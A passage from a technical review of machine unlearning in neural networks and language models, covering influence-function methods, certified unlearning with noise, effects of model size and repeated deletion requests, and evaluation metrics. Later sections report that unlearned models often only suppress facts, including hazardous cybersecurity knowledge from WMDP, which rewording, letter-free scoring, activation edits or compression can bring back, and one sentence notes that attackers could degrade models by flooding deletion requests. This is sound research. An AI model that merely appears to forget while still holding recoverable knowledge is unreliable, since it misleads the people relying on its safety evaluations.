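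A developer can also compute the Hessian for the final layer alone. With 512 inputs and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, so its Hessian has only about 26 million entries. If the earlier layers are fixed, the loss for the final layer is also convex. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut, but only to decide how strongly gradient ascent should act on each forgotten example. The shortcut assumes that removing an example would hardly change the features computed by the earlier layers, which is doubtful if the network learned some of those features from the forget set.

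### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

Even a well-computed influence estimate may not match the result of retraining a deep network. In a 2021 study, Basu and others found that the estimates became erratic as networks grew deeper. According to Fan and colleagues' summary of the results, accuracy also depended on the network's width, architecture and regularisation, and the estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining.

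Bae and others replied that influence estimates roughly predict what would happen if training continued from the current weights without the example, with a penalty keeping the weights and predictions close to the original ones, rather than the result of full retraining. On this view, comparing the estimates with a network retrained from scratch makes them look worse than they are. This is a good defence of using influence functions to explain a model's behaviour, but it doesn't help much with unlearning, where the retrained model is the standard. A model kept close to the original may also retain what the original learned from the forget set.

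Some newer methods address the technical problems. One of them, Bui and colleagues' CureNewton, sets the damping automatically, in proportion to the length of the step. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the step s in the nearly flat direction above satisfies s(0.001 + s) = 0.01, which gives a length of about 0.1 instead of 10. Short steps get little damping. They report results competitive with other unlearning methods. However, the right constant depends on how quickly the network's curvature can change, which is hard to determine.

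*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids inverting the Hessian, H. The method estimates how training would have gone without a given example, using the same starting weights and batches. The actual and hypothetical runs are identical until the batch containing the example. At that step, the example's gradient creates a difference between their weights, and each later step multiplies the difference by approximately I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, the difference in a direction with curvature 2 shrinks by a fifth at every step, so only about 1% remains after 20 steps, while the difference in a flat direction does not shrink.

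The developer adds up these differences over the whole run and stores one vector for each training example. To delete an example later, the developer adds its vector to the weights, which takes milliseconds. The method doesn't require a convex loss or training to a minimum, and it avoids the problem of distant minima by comparing two runs with the same seed. Qiao and colleagues report that deletions did little harm to the model's performance. But the multiplication at each step is approximate, so the result differs somewhat from retraining.

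Storage is again a limit. Each vector has one entry per model weight, so a million examples and a model with a billion weights would require 10¹⁵ numbers, or about 4,000 terabytes. The computation grows with the square of the number of examples, and the developer must do it before any deletion request arrives.

### Hiding the remaining error with noise

A small error in the weights can still reveal a deleted example. Guo and colleagues give a case in which only one training example has a non-zero value in some coordinate. A linear model retrained without that example, with a penalty on large weights, would give the coordinate a weight of exactly zero. If unlearning leaves a weight of 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the example was in the training data.

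Certified unlearning hides such traces with random noise. The developer proves that the updated weights are within some distance Δ of the retrained weights, then adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight. Zhang and colleagues use the standard formula for the noise's standard deviation,

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where ε and δ are the limits in the definition of approximate unlearning. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001, σ is about 4.8 times Δ. The noise has to be several times wider than the possible gap between the two models, or an observer could tell which one it was centred on. If the proven bound is ten times the true error, the developer must add ten times as much noise as the true error would require.

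The number of weights matters because the developer doesn't know the direction of the error and must add noise in every direction. With d weights, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√d. For a billion weights and the same ε and δ, that length is about 150,000 times Δ. The damage also depends on curvature, since noise in a flat direction does little harm. If the weights are at a minimum of the loss, small noise raises the expected loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

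Linear models suit this approach best. Guo and colleagues add the randomness during training, as a random linear term in the loss, and keep a running total of the error bounds after each deletion. When the total exceeds what the randomness can hide, the developer retrains. They tested this on a million scene photographs, using features from a network already trained on public images. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.0001, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, and the classifier could handle over 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. But the guarantee covers only the final linear classifier, so it doesn't apply to requests to delete data used to train the feature network.

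When there is no public data, the developer can train the feature network with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1. Their removable linear classifier reached 71.2% accuracy using the private features, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

### Certificates for neural networks

Zhang and colleagues extended the Newton approach to three image classifiers, the largest a ResNet-18. They limited the length of the weight vector during training and added a damping term, λ, to the Hessian. They then compared the proven bound on the distance from a retrained model with the actual distance. The results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

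| Damping λ | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.2 |

The bound improves enormously, but the actual error hardly changed. The weight vectors had a maximum length of 20, so no two trained models could be more than 40 apart. A developer who left the original model unchanged could therefore claim a bound of 40, which is better than any in the table. Heavy damping also shrinks the update towards zero, so the bound improves as the method changes the model less.

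The guarantees were very weak, with ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. When ε is 100, the factor e^ε is about 3 × 10⁴³, and when δ is 1 the definition allows any outcome, because no probability exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues also set the loss's smoothness constants to 1 without measuring them, and acknowledge that this can make the stated guarantee imprecise. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 83.0%, but accuracy on the 1,000 forgotten images was 87.8%, almost the same as the original model's 88.0%, while the retrained model's was 82.7%.

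Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, obtained much stronger guarantees without using the Hessian. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, first shrinks the weight vector if it exceeds a set length, then trains on the retain set, limiting the length of each gradient and adding noise to every weight at each step. Shrinking the weights limits how far apart the original and retrained models can be at the start, and limiting the gradients controls how much further each step can separate them. The noise gradually hides the remaining difference. The guarantee doesn't require a convex or smooth loss. Once it holds, the developer can continue with ordinary training on the retain set to repair the damage to the model.

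They certified two small networks at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 after removing a random 10% of the data. One had about 4,000 weights and classified digits, and the other had about 20,000 and classified CIFAR-10 images. In the CIFAR-10 run they plot, accuracy dropped almost to zero during the noisy steps, then recovered. The network reached 35% accuracy after 6 passes over the data, compared with 11 for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. The proportional saving was smaller at the higher accuracy. In another experiment, they certified only a small network on top of a fixed ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. On CIFAR-100, the combined model reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

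The noise degrades larger networks more. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary training. The certificate would still hold for such a model, because it requires the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained model that has been through the same noisy procedure, even if both are useless.

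Dolgova and Stich also identify a conflict between accuracy and speed. Koloskova and colleagues' guarantee holds for any starting weights, including random ones, so an observer should struggle to tell whether noisy fine-tuning began from a trained model or a random start. If the method reliably produced an accurate model from a trained one in a few steps, it would therefore have to do nearly as well from a random start. But then it would be a faster way to train a model from scratch. By this argument, most of the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured should also appear with a random start, so those savings may owe little to what the original model had learned.

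Dolgova and Stich's solution is to divide the weight space into blocks, add noise to one block at a time, and finish with ordinary training. Each weight gets as much noise as it would if noise were added to all the blocks at once, but with four equal blocks the noise vector at each step is half as long. They also replace the worst-case distance between the starting models with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. They get this estimate by training ten pairs of models, where both models in a pair use the same seeds but one is trained on the full data and the other with some of it removed.

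In a test that removed one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the unlearned model had a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46. The 20 training runs needed to estimate the distance would take much longer than a single retraining. A developer could reuse the estimate for similar deletions, but a different kind of deletion request may require a new one. If the real distance is greater than the estimate, the same amount of noise gives a weaker guarantee.

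None of these experiments certified all the weights of a large language model. The largest network certified in full was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest Llama-3 model Yin and colleagues tested. Koloskova and colleagues say that the number of weights is a main obstacle to scaling their method.

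## Whether larger models are harder to unlearn

Certified unlearning gets harder as the number of weights grows, because it has to add noise to every weight. Ordinary gradient methods add no noise, so only experiments can show whether they also work worse in larger models. Larger models usually train on more text, so a given fact appears more often in their training data. A widely used model is also likely to receive more and larger deletion requests. Model size, repetition of facts, and the number and size of requests could each make unlearning harder, so each needs its own test.

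"Harder" can also mean that a model forgets less, loses more of its other abilities, or appears to forget while keeping the information in another form. To test the effect of the number of weights, an experimenter can train models of several sizes on the same data, tune the method for each, and check for all three problems. To test the effect of exposure, they can compare frequent and rare facts in one model at the same loss of utility. To test the effect of the forget set's size, they can compare removing a few items with removing many. Repeated requests make unlearning harder if they do more damage than removing the same items separately or all at once, or if later updates bring back what earlier ones removed.

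### Forgotten questions and surviving biographies

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from small models. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights from scratch on the biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birthday, university and employer, and each fact had a matching question. The models trained on all the biographies but only on the questions about half of the people. They still scored about 80% on questions about the other half, so they had learned to use facts from the biographies to answer questions.

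Krishnan and colleagues then made the models unlearn the answers to one type of question at a time, such as questions about employers, for a chosen group of people. They used gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, each with a retain loss. Afterwards they asked each model the questions again and gave it the start of a biography to see whether it would complete the fact. In the 20-million-weight model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on the forgotten questions below 20%, but the model could still complete many of the biographies. After refusal training, accuracy on the biographies never fell below 98%.

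The gap between the two tests widened with model size. Under both gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger models did worse on the forgotten questions but better on the corresponding biographies. An evaluator who used only the questions would have concluded that the larger models had forgotten more.

This is partly because the forget loss covered only the questions and answers, not the biographies that had taught the models the facts. The models had never trained on those questions, so retraining without them would have changed nothing. The experiment shows that suppressing a fact in one form can leave it intact in another, and that this happened more in larger models. It did not test whether larger models would keep the facts if the developer unlearned the biographies themselves.

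The unlearning settings also differed between sizes. After a search, Krishnan and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20 for the two smaller models, and 0.00008 and 25 for the two larger ones. A lower learning rate and a higher retain weight both tend to keep a model close to its original state, which would help the model retain the biographies. A developer would also tune the settings for each size, so the wider gap could well appear in practice. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the models' weights from that of the settings.

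### How often the model saw the fact

The same experiment gives better evidence about exposure. Krishnan and colleagues made the biographies of one sixth of the people ten times as common in the training data, with the same facts in varied wording. In the 20-million-weight model, accuracy on the forgotten questions fell by similar amounts for this high-exposure group and for a group with ordinary exposure, but biography accuracy ended up about 20 points higher for the high-exposure group. The difference appeared at every model size, under both gradient ascent and SimNPO. The two groups differed only in exposure, and each model used the same settings for both.

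Krishnan and colleagues then tested real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. They sorted capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts into frequent, medium and rare groups, then unlearned 100 frequent or rare facts at a time, using the medium group as the retain set. The median count was roughly 170 to 820 times higher in the frequent groups than in the rare ones.

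One test after unlearning used reworded questions, and another measured how strongly the model favoured "true" when shown a question with its correct answer. Scores on both tests fell further for rare facts than for frequent ones. For a similar loss of utility, the model either kept more of its ability to answer questions about frequent facts than about rare ones, or lost that ability but still scored 99% or more on the true-or-false test for frequent facts.

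Frequent facts are also connected to more other facts than rare ones are. Text about China mentions Beijing in connection with politics, sport and history, so the model could recover the answer from many related facts. The OLMo results alone can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of these connections, but they agree with the controlled experiment, where the extra biographies added no new facts.

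Workable settings were harder to find for OLMo than for the GPT-2 models, and the search led to collapse more often than to effective forgetting. This may be because larger models are more fragile, but OLMo also differed from the GPT-2 models in its training data and in what it had to forget.

### From half a billion to 13 billion weights

Two further studies report that larger models forget less. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to make Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights forget famous people. Their method generates several answers to each question and rewards those that avoid a list of words and phrases associated with the person. After unlearning, larger models retained more knowledge of these people on all three kinds of test question, while the models' general abilities stayed about the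 same.

However, this comparison shows only the scores after unlearning, and larger models probably scored higher on questions about famous people before it. In the main experiment, on a different model with 3.8 billion weights, the score on direct questions fell from 0.52 to 0.42, a loss of about a fifth. If every Qwen model lost a fifth of its score, a smaller one that started at 0.30 would end at 0.24, and a larger one that started at 0.50 would end at 0.40. The larger model would still score higher, even though the method had worked equally well on both.

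In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, which handles images and text, on 20 invented people, and checked what it had learned before making it unlearn a fifth of the data. The 7-billion-weight version initially gave 92% of the personal details correctly, and the 13-billion version 96%. After unlearning with NPO, they still gave 22% and 36% of the details they were meant to forget when questions named the person. The 4-point difference in starting scores is too small to explain this 14-point gap.

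But the larger model had also kept more of what it was supposed to keep. After NPO, it gave 63% of the retained details, compared with 50% for the smaller model. The gap between retained and forgotten details was therefore almost the same, at 27 points for the larger model and 29 for the smaller. Gradient ascent also left similar gaps at both sizes. Kwon and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both models, so the larger one may have been at an earlier stage of a similar process. Under gradient difference, though, the larger model was less selective, with a gap of 37 points compared with 46.

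The larger model also lost less of its general ability. NPO lowered the smaller model's score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, by 2.6 points and the larger model's by 0.3. This too could be because the same settings changed the larger model less.

The evidence against a size effect includes a study of the same Qwen2.5 family. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, fine-tuned models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on TOFU's invented authors, then unlearned 20 of them. Before unlearning, larger models reproduced the answers much more closely. The average word overlap with the true answers followed the curve

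score = C·N^a,

where N is the number of weights in billions and a was 0.269. On this curve, the overlap doubles from the smallest model to the largest, which was close to a perfect score.

After SimNPO, the exponent was −0.0036, so the fitted overlap was about 0.38 at both ends of the range. On reworded questions, the overlap rose only from 0.33 to 0.35. Utility had an exponent of 0.149 and rose from about 0.42 to 0.62. Di Gennaro and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own method, MASC, which lowers the score of each forgotten word relative to its closest rivals. MASC stops once few enough of the forgotten words still dominate their rivals, which partly ensures that models of different sizes forget to a similar extent. SimNPO has no such rule, so its flat curve is stronger evidence than MASC's.

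Larger models probably had higher utility before unlearning, so the rise in utility with size doesn't necessarily mean that they suffered less damage. Equal scores also don't mean that the models had forgotten. When Di Gennaro and colleagues ran the full TOFU comparison on Llama-2-7B, every method failed the forget quality test, and the best p-value was about 0.0000003.

These results are compatible with the widening gap in the GPT-2 models. TOFU's fictitious authors appear only in questions and answers, and the unlearning covered those same questions and answers. There were no separate biographies that it could have missed. Rewording a question is also a much milder test than switching to another kind of text.

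Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, found no consistent relationship between model size and the difficulty of unlearning. They invented 60 people with photographs, fingerprints, documents and written facts, then unlearned five of them from models that handle images and text. Gradient ascent on the two LLaVA models gave the opposite result to Kwon and colleagues' experiment (see table). The table also includes results for Qwen3-VL with MMUnlearner, which updates only the weights most closely tied to the target. Here, the updates were restricted to the language part of the model.

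| Study | Model | Method | Forgotten facts still given | Retained facts still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 27% | 57% |
| Kwon and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Gradient ascent | 40% | 68% |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gradient ascent | 98% | 99.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Gradient ascent | 55% | 66% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | MMUnlearner | 40% | 79% |
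| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | MMUnlearner | 45% | 94% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | MMUnlearner | 14% | 64% |

The largest of the three Qwen models forgot the most, but it also lost the most knowledge it was supposed to keep. The middle-sized model forgot the least and kept the most of that knowledge. Starting scores don't explain this pattern, because all three models gave 98.6% of the facts before unlearning.

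One comparison resembles the gap in the GPT-2 models. After MMUnlearner, both LLaVA models, when asked directly, still gave 42% of the facts they were meant to forget, and both kept about 94% of the facts they were meant to retain. But on questions that required combining several clues about a person, the smaller model answered 13% correctly and the larger one 31%. The Qwen models did not show the same pattern, scoring 47%, 76% and 33% on such questions from smallest to largest.

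### Possible effects of extra weights

The first reason size might make unlearning harder is that larger models memorise more. Di Gennaro and colleagues measured this directly, but their larger models did not remember more after unlearning. Stronger memorisation can also help unlearning, since in Chang and Khanna's theory memorised random details are easier to remove than common patterns. A fact that appears ten times in the training data in different wordings is not such a random detail, which may be why frequent facts are hard to unlearn.

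Kwon and colleagues suggest instead that larger models store information more redundantly, so some copies survive unlearning. This would also explain the GPT-2 results, but neither experiment looked for the copies. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) examines internal connections and reports that examples that are easy to unlearn rely mainly on those in the earlier layers, while hard examples rely mainly on deeper ones. This is a difference between examples, so it doesn't establish that a model with more layers stores the same fact in more places.

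Extra weights could also make unlearning easier by giving the model room to change its response to one example without changing its responses to others. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on image classifiers by varying the width of each layer. They tuned five unlearning methods separately for each width, which avoids the problem of using the same settings at different sizes. Networks wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training images usually unlearned better than narrower ones. Alon and Dar also mapped the classifiers' predictions and found that unlearning changed the wide networks' predictions mainly near the forgotten images and left most others unchanged.

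Some narrow networks also did well on the privacy test, which measured whether an attacker could distinguish forgotten images from new ones by their loss. These networks had memorised little, so telling the images apart was already difficult before unlearning.

According to *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025), spare capacity can cause a different problem. A model that fits all its data perfectly gets no gradient from the retained examples. For example, a two-weight linear model that outputs 1 for both the retained input (1, 0) and the forgotten input (0, 1) has weights (1, 1). Any second weight would fit the retained example equally well, so fitting the retain set is not enough to define successful unlearning.

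Block and colleagues therefore look for the simplest model that fits the retained data. In this example, that is the model with the smallest weights, (1, 0). Their method finds it by changing the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect the retained outputs. On this account, spare capacity allows a precise change, but ordinary gradient descent on the retain set doesn't find that change.

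It is unclear how far either result applies to large language models. Alon and Dar added weights while keeping the data fixed, and their widest networks were only as wide as a standard image classifier. Developers of language models usually add training data along with weights, and the models don't fit all of it perfectly. A language model with many more weights may therefore have no more spare capacity for each fact than a smaller one.

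### Larger forget sets

In the original TOFU experiments, forgetting 10 or 20 authors did far more damage than forgetting two. This may be partly because, with the same batch size and number of passes, forgetting 20 authors takes ten times as many steps as forgetting two, and gradient ascent moves the model further with every step. Zhang and colleagues made NPO handle much larger forget sets by giving the retain loss more weight, so the size of the set is not an absolute limit.

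Larger forget sets also make TOFU's test stricter. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap D between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. With n questions for each model, the p-value is approximately

p = 2 exp(−nD²).

Suppose D is 0.2. With the 40 questions about two authors, p is about 0.4, so the method passes easily. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the same D gives a p of about 0.0000002. A method can therefore seem to fail on a larger forget set even if it gets equally close to the retrained model.

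Sun and colleagues compared removing one person with removing five, using a score without this dependence. They tested MMUnlearner on five models and four kinds of question. The share of information the models were meant to forget but still gave was higher after removing five people in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and unchanged in two. On questions that combined several clues, it rose by 13 to 64 points. On direct questions about facts, it rose in three models but fell by 27 points in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 12 in Qwen3-VL-8B, the larger model in each family. The scores for removing one person are less certain because they rest on only 81 questions, nine of which combined clues.

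### One request after another

A developer who receives requests over months has to start each update from a model that earlier updates have already changed. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares this with unlearning each request's data separately from the original model. For about the same amount of forgetting, sequential unlearning reduced utility more, and the loss per request grew. The paper calls this "cascading degradation". Damage from the first requests weakens the model's memory of the data in later ones, and similar requests repeatedly affect related material.

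In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a single unlearning run with gradient ascent had little effect on Llama-3-8B, but after only 25 sequential requests, accuracy fell sharply on both the forget and retain sets. They trace part of this decline to wording that the requests share. If many of the texts to forget contain the same common words, each update lowers the probability of those words again, until the model can hardly use them anywhere. An attacker could exploit this by sending many deletion requests.

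Xu and colleagues' method, FIT, discards passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless they strongly affect the model's loss on the request. Filtering by similarity alone would be dangerous, because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but contain different personal data. FIT then chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning loss for each request and updates only the most relevant layers. Xu and colleagues tested sequences of up to 300 requests on models with up to 14 billion weights, and report that FIT preserved strong performance on general tests after hundreds of requests.

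*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) requires each new unlearning update to leave earlier deletions largely intact, without using the deleted data again. In its experiments, two previous methods for repeated requests failed to maintain both forgetting and utility, while the paper's method preserved more utility on TOFU and on real-world knowledge.

Developers could also unlearn all the accumulated data together each time a request arrives, an option described in *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models. This prevents damage from compounding. If requests were handled one after another and each removed 3% of the remaining utility, a model would have 54% left after 20 requests and 5% after 100, and *SoK* notes that the loss per request is often much greater than 3%. But joint unlearning requires developers to keep a copy of the original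 model and all the data that people have asked them to delete.

### The sizes tested and the sizes in use

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest in use. Xu and colleagues note that most earlier work on repeated unlearning requests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The largest model in the comparisons across sizes had 13 billion. Llama 3 405B has about 31 times as many weights as that model, and about 1,900 times as many as the largest of Krishnan and colleagues' GPT-2 models.

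Trends from the smaller models can't simply be extended to 405 billion weights. Di Gennaro and colleagues' curve for utility after SimNPO fits their four model sizes very well, but at 405 billion it would give a score of 1.14, above the maximum of 1. The curve must flatten somewhere, and forgetting could change in ways that don't appear in the small models.

So far, the claim that frequent facts are harder to remove is much better supported than the claim that extra weights in themselves make unlearning harder. A developer can't assume that a method tuned on a 7-billion-weight model will remove less from a larger one or damage it less. Two studies of gradient ascent on the two LLaVA models found opposite results, so the data and settings can outweigh a near doubling in size.

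A better test would tune each method separately at every model size, report scores before and after unlearning, and include a retrained reference model for each size. The references matter because the target score can change with model size. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model's average margin was lower with eight billion weights than with one billion, so the same score after unlearning would be a different distance from the target at each size. Retraining such references is practical mainly for facts learned in fine-tuning.

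## Accuracy and answer scores as evidence of forgetting

Developers rarely have a retrained model to compare with, so they usually check unlearning by asking the model about the forget set and scoring its answers. These scores are quick to compute, but they measure only how the model responds to particular questions, so a model can reach the target score while still retaining the information.

### What each score measures

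Accuracy is the share of questions or images in the forget set that the model gets right. A low score shows that the model fails in the tested format, but the target is the score that a model retrained without the forget set would get. If the forget set is a random sample of the training images, that score is close to the accuracy on test images. For facts that a model could have learned only from the forget set, it is the score from random guessing, about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

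ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in an answer and in the reference answer. Every word counts equally, so a wrong answer in the right style can score well. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues asked an unlearned model about the parents of one of TOFU's fictitious authors. The correct answer was that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, but its sentence repeated 11 of the 14 words in the reference answer, in order. A response that contains the right answer can also score badly. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning cut ROUGE from 1.00 to 0.20 on a question about the language an author writes in, but the response still included the correct answer, "English".

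Answer probability combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the correct answer, so it falls if any of them becomes less likely, including those that carry no information. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and only one of them states the fact. If unlearning lowers the other nine from 0.95 to 0.5 and leaves the token that states the fact at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.57 to 0.002, even though the model gives the fact the same probability as before.

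TOFU's truth ratio avoids some of this by comparing the probability of the true answer with the average probability of five similarly worded false ones. If the false answers average 0.06 and the true one has 0.10, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio close to that of a model retrained without the forgotten data shows that the unlearned model favours the true answer no more than the retrained one does. But a broken model that gives every answer a hundredth of these probabilities also has a ratio of 0.6, so the ratio has to be interpreted together with the model's utility.

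A high forget quality means only that a test found no difference between the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, and with few questions the test can miss large differences. With the 40 questions about two authors, a model can still pass when the two cumulative distributions differ by as much as 30 percentage points. For example, 50% of the questions could have a truth ratio below some level in the unlearned model, but only 20% in the retrained one. With the 400 questions about 20 authors, the limit is just under ten points. Forget quality is also a p-value, not the probability that the model has forgotten, so a score of 0.99 does not mean twice as much forgetting as 0.5.

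### Scores that fall too far

A score far below the retrained model's can reveal what the model was supposed to forget, even though evaluators often count a lower score as better. Suppose an unlearned model answers 100 four-option questions and gets all of them wrong. Random guessing would produce this result about three times in ten trillion attempts, so the model must still have some way of recognising the right answers. Anyone who noticed this could rule out the option the model chose for each question. If the questions had only two options, they could recover every answer by taking the other option.

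The same applies to the truth ratio. If unlearning makes the true answer far less likely than the five false ones, someone who compares all six can identify it. And if an otherwise fluent model produces gibberish only when asked about one person, an observer can infer that somebody asked for that person's data to be removed.

Such overshooting happens in practice, as SimNPO's results on MUSE's news articles showed.

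### Suppression and removal

Two models can give equally poor answers about a forgotten author even if one has had the information removed and the other has only suppressed it and still holds it in its weights. The model whose information was removed could give the answers again only if someone supplied them.

A recovery test is meant to distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge by changing the questions or the weights slightly and scoring the model again. If the answers return, and the change itself did not supply them, unlearning only suppressed them. If they do not return, removal is more plausible but still unproven, because a different test might recover them. A recovery test also needs a comparison model retrained without the data to be forgotten, because a model that never learned the answers will sometimes guess correctly, and any training in the test may improve its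 guesses.

### The same facts under different questions

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a high forget quality predicts resistance to recovery. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these put extra text or learned numbers before each question instead of changing the weights. Their forget quality was below 0.01 with 20 authors to forget, so the researchers left them out of the recovery test. The other four were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO makes the forgotten answer less likely while training the model to give plausible alternatives.

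For the recovery test, a second language model rewrote the 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight styles and revised the versions that failed. This model had not been trained on TOFU, so it could not have supplied the answers. A third model scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Model | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
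|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also had a forget quality above 0.9 with larger forget sets. They succeeded by TOFU's standard, yet their recovery rates were at most 15 percentage points below those of a model without unlearning. However, the test with two authors is weak. With 40 questions, a forget quality of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of 12.5 percentage points between the two distributions.

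The recovery rates probably overstate how much the models retained. Gupta and colleagues did not run the recovery test on a retrained model, so we can't tell how often a model that had never seen the data would have scored above 0.2. It might have been quite often. One of the researchers checked ten responses and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. Two wrong answers had counted as recoveries, including the one about the architect and the journalist, which scored 0.739. A correct answer had scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Across all 1,280 responses, the scores closely followed ROUGE, with a correlation of 0.924, so shared wording evidently raised the scores. In Garg and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, even a retrained model had a word overlap of 0.43 with the true answers.

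Some recoveries are beyond doubt. The NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how one author's writing had been influenced by his parents' professions, which a model without that information would not produce by luck. The AltPO model named the literary prize that another author had won. The experiment therefore proves that these methods suppressed some facts without removing them, but the proportion is uncertain. Microsoft's account of the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), likewise distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that resists recovery.

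Translating the questions without strategically rewriting them had much less effect. Gupta and colleagues tested seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) had a ROUGE score above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These low rates are weak evidence that the facts were inaccessible in those languages. ROUGE counts shared words, so a correct answer in Japanese would score close to zero against an English reference. Gupta and colleagues also report no rate for the original model, which had learned the facts in English and may have struggled with the translated questions too. Qiu and colleagues review other experiments in which unlearning in one language did not necessarily carry over to others, and sometimes reinforced harmful content in them.

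### Letters and full answers

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate forgetting. Evaluators usually show the model four lettered options and record the letter with the highest probability. Unlearning can disrupt the model's choice of letter while leaving it able to recognise the correct answer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that some of the models scored close to 25% on the lettered multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing. It also reports that when the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right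 answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the cause inside the models. With the methods that did best on the lettered test, text about cybersecurity seemed to trigger a disruption in the model's later computations. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers, and the model suppressed it only near the output. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

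That restoration copies something from the original model, so it could bring the facts back with it. Another experiment by Shone and Dunlap is less open to this objection. After unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the models' internal activity shifted in a common direction when they processed cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed this shift, the share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a single direction could hardly add the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must already have contained them.

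### Rounding and pruning the weights

Qiu and colleagues note that developers often compress large models before putting them into use. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, and pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest. Both can bring back a forgotten fact, even though in their simplest forms they use no training data and so cannot teach the model that fact.

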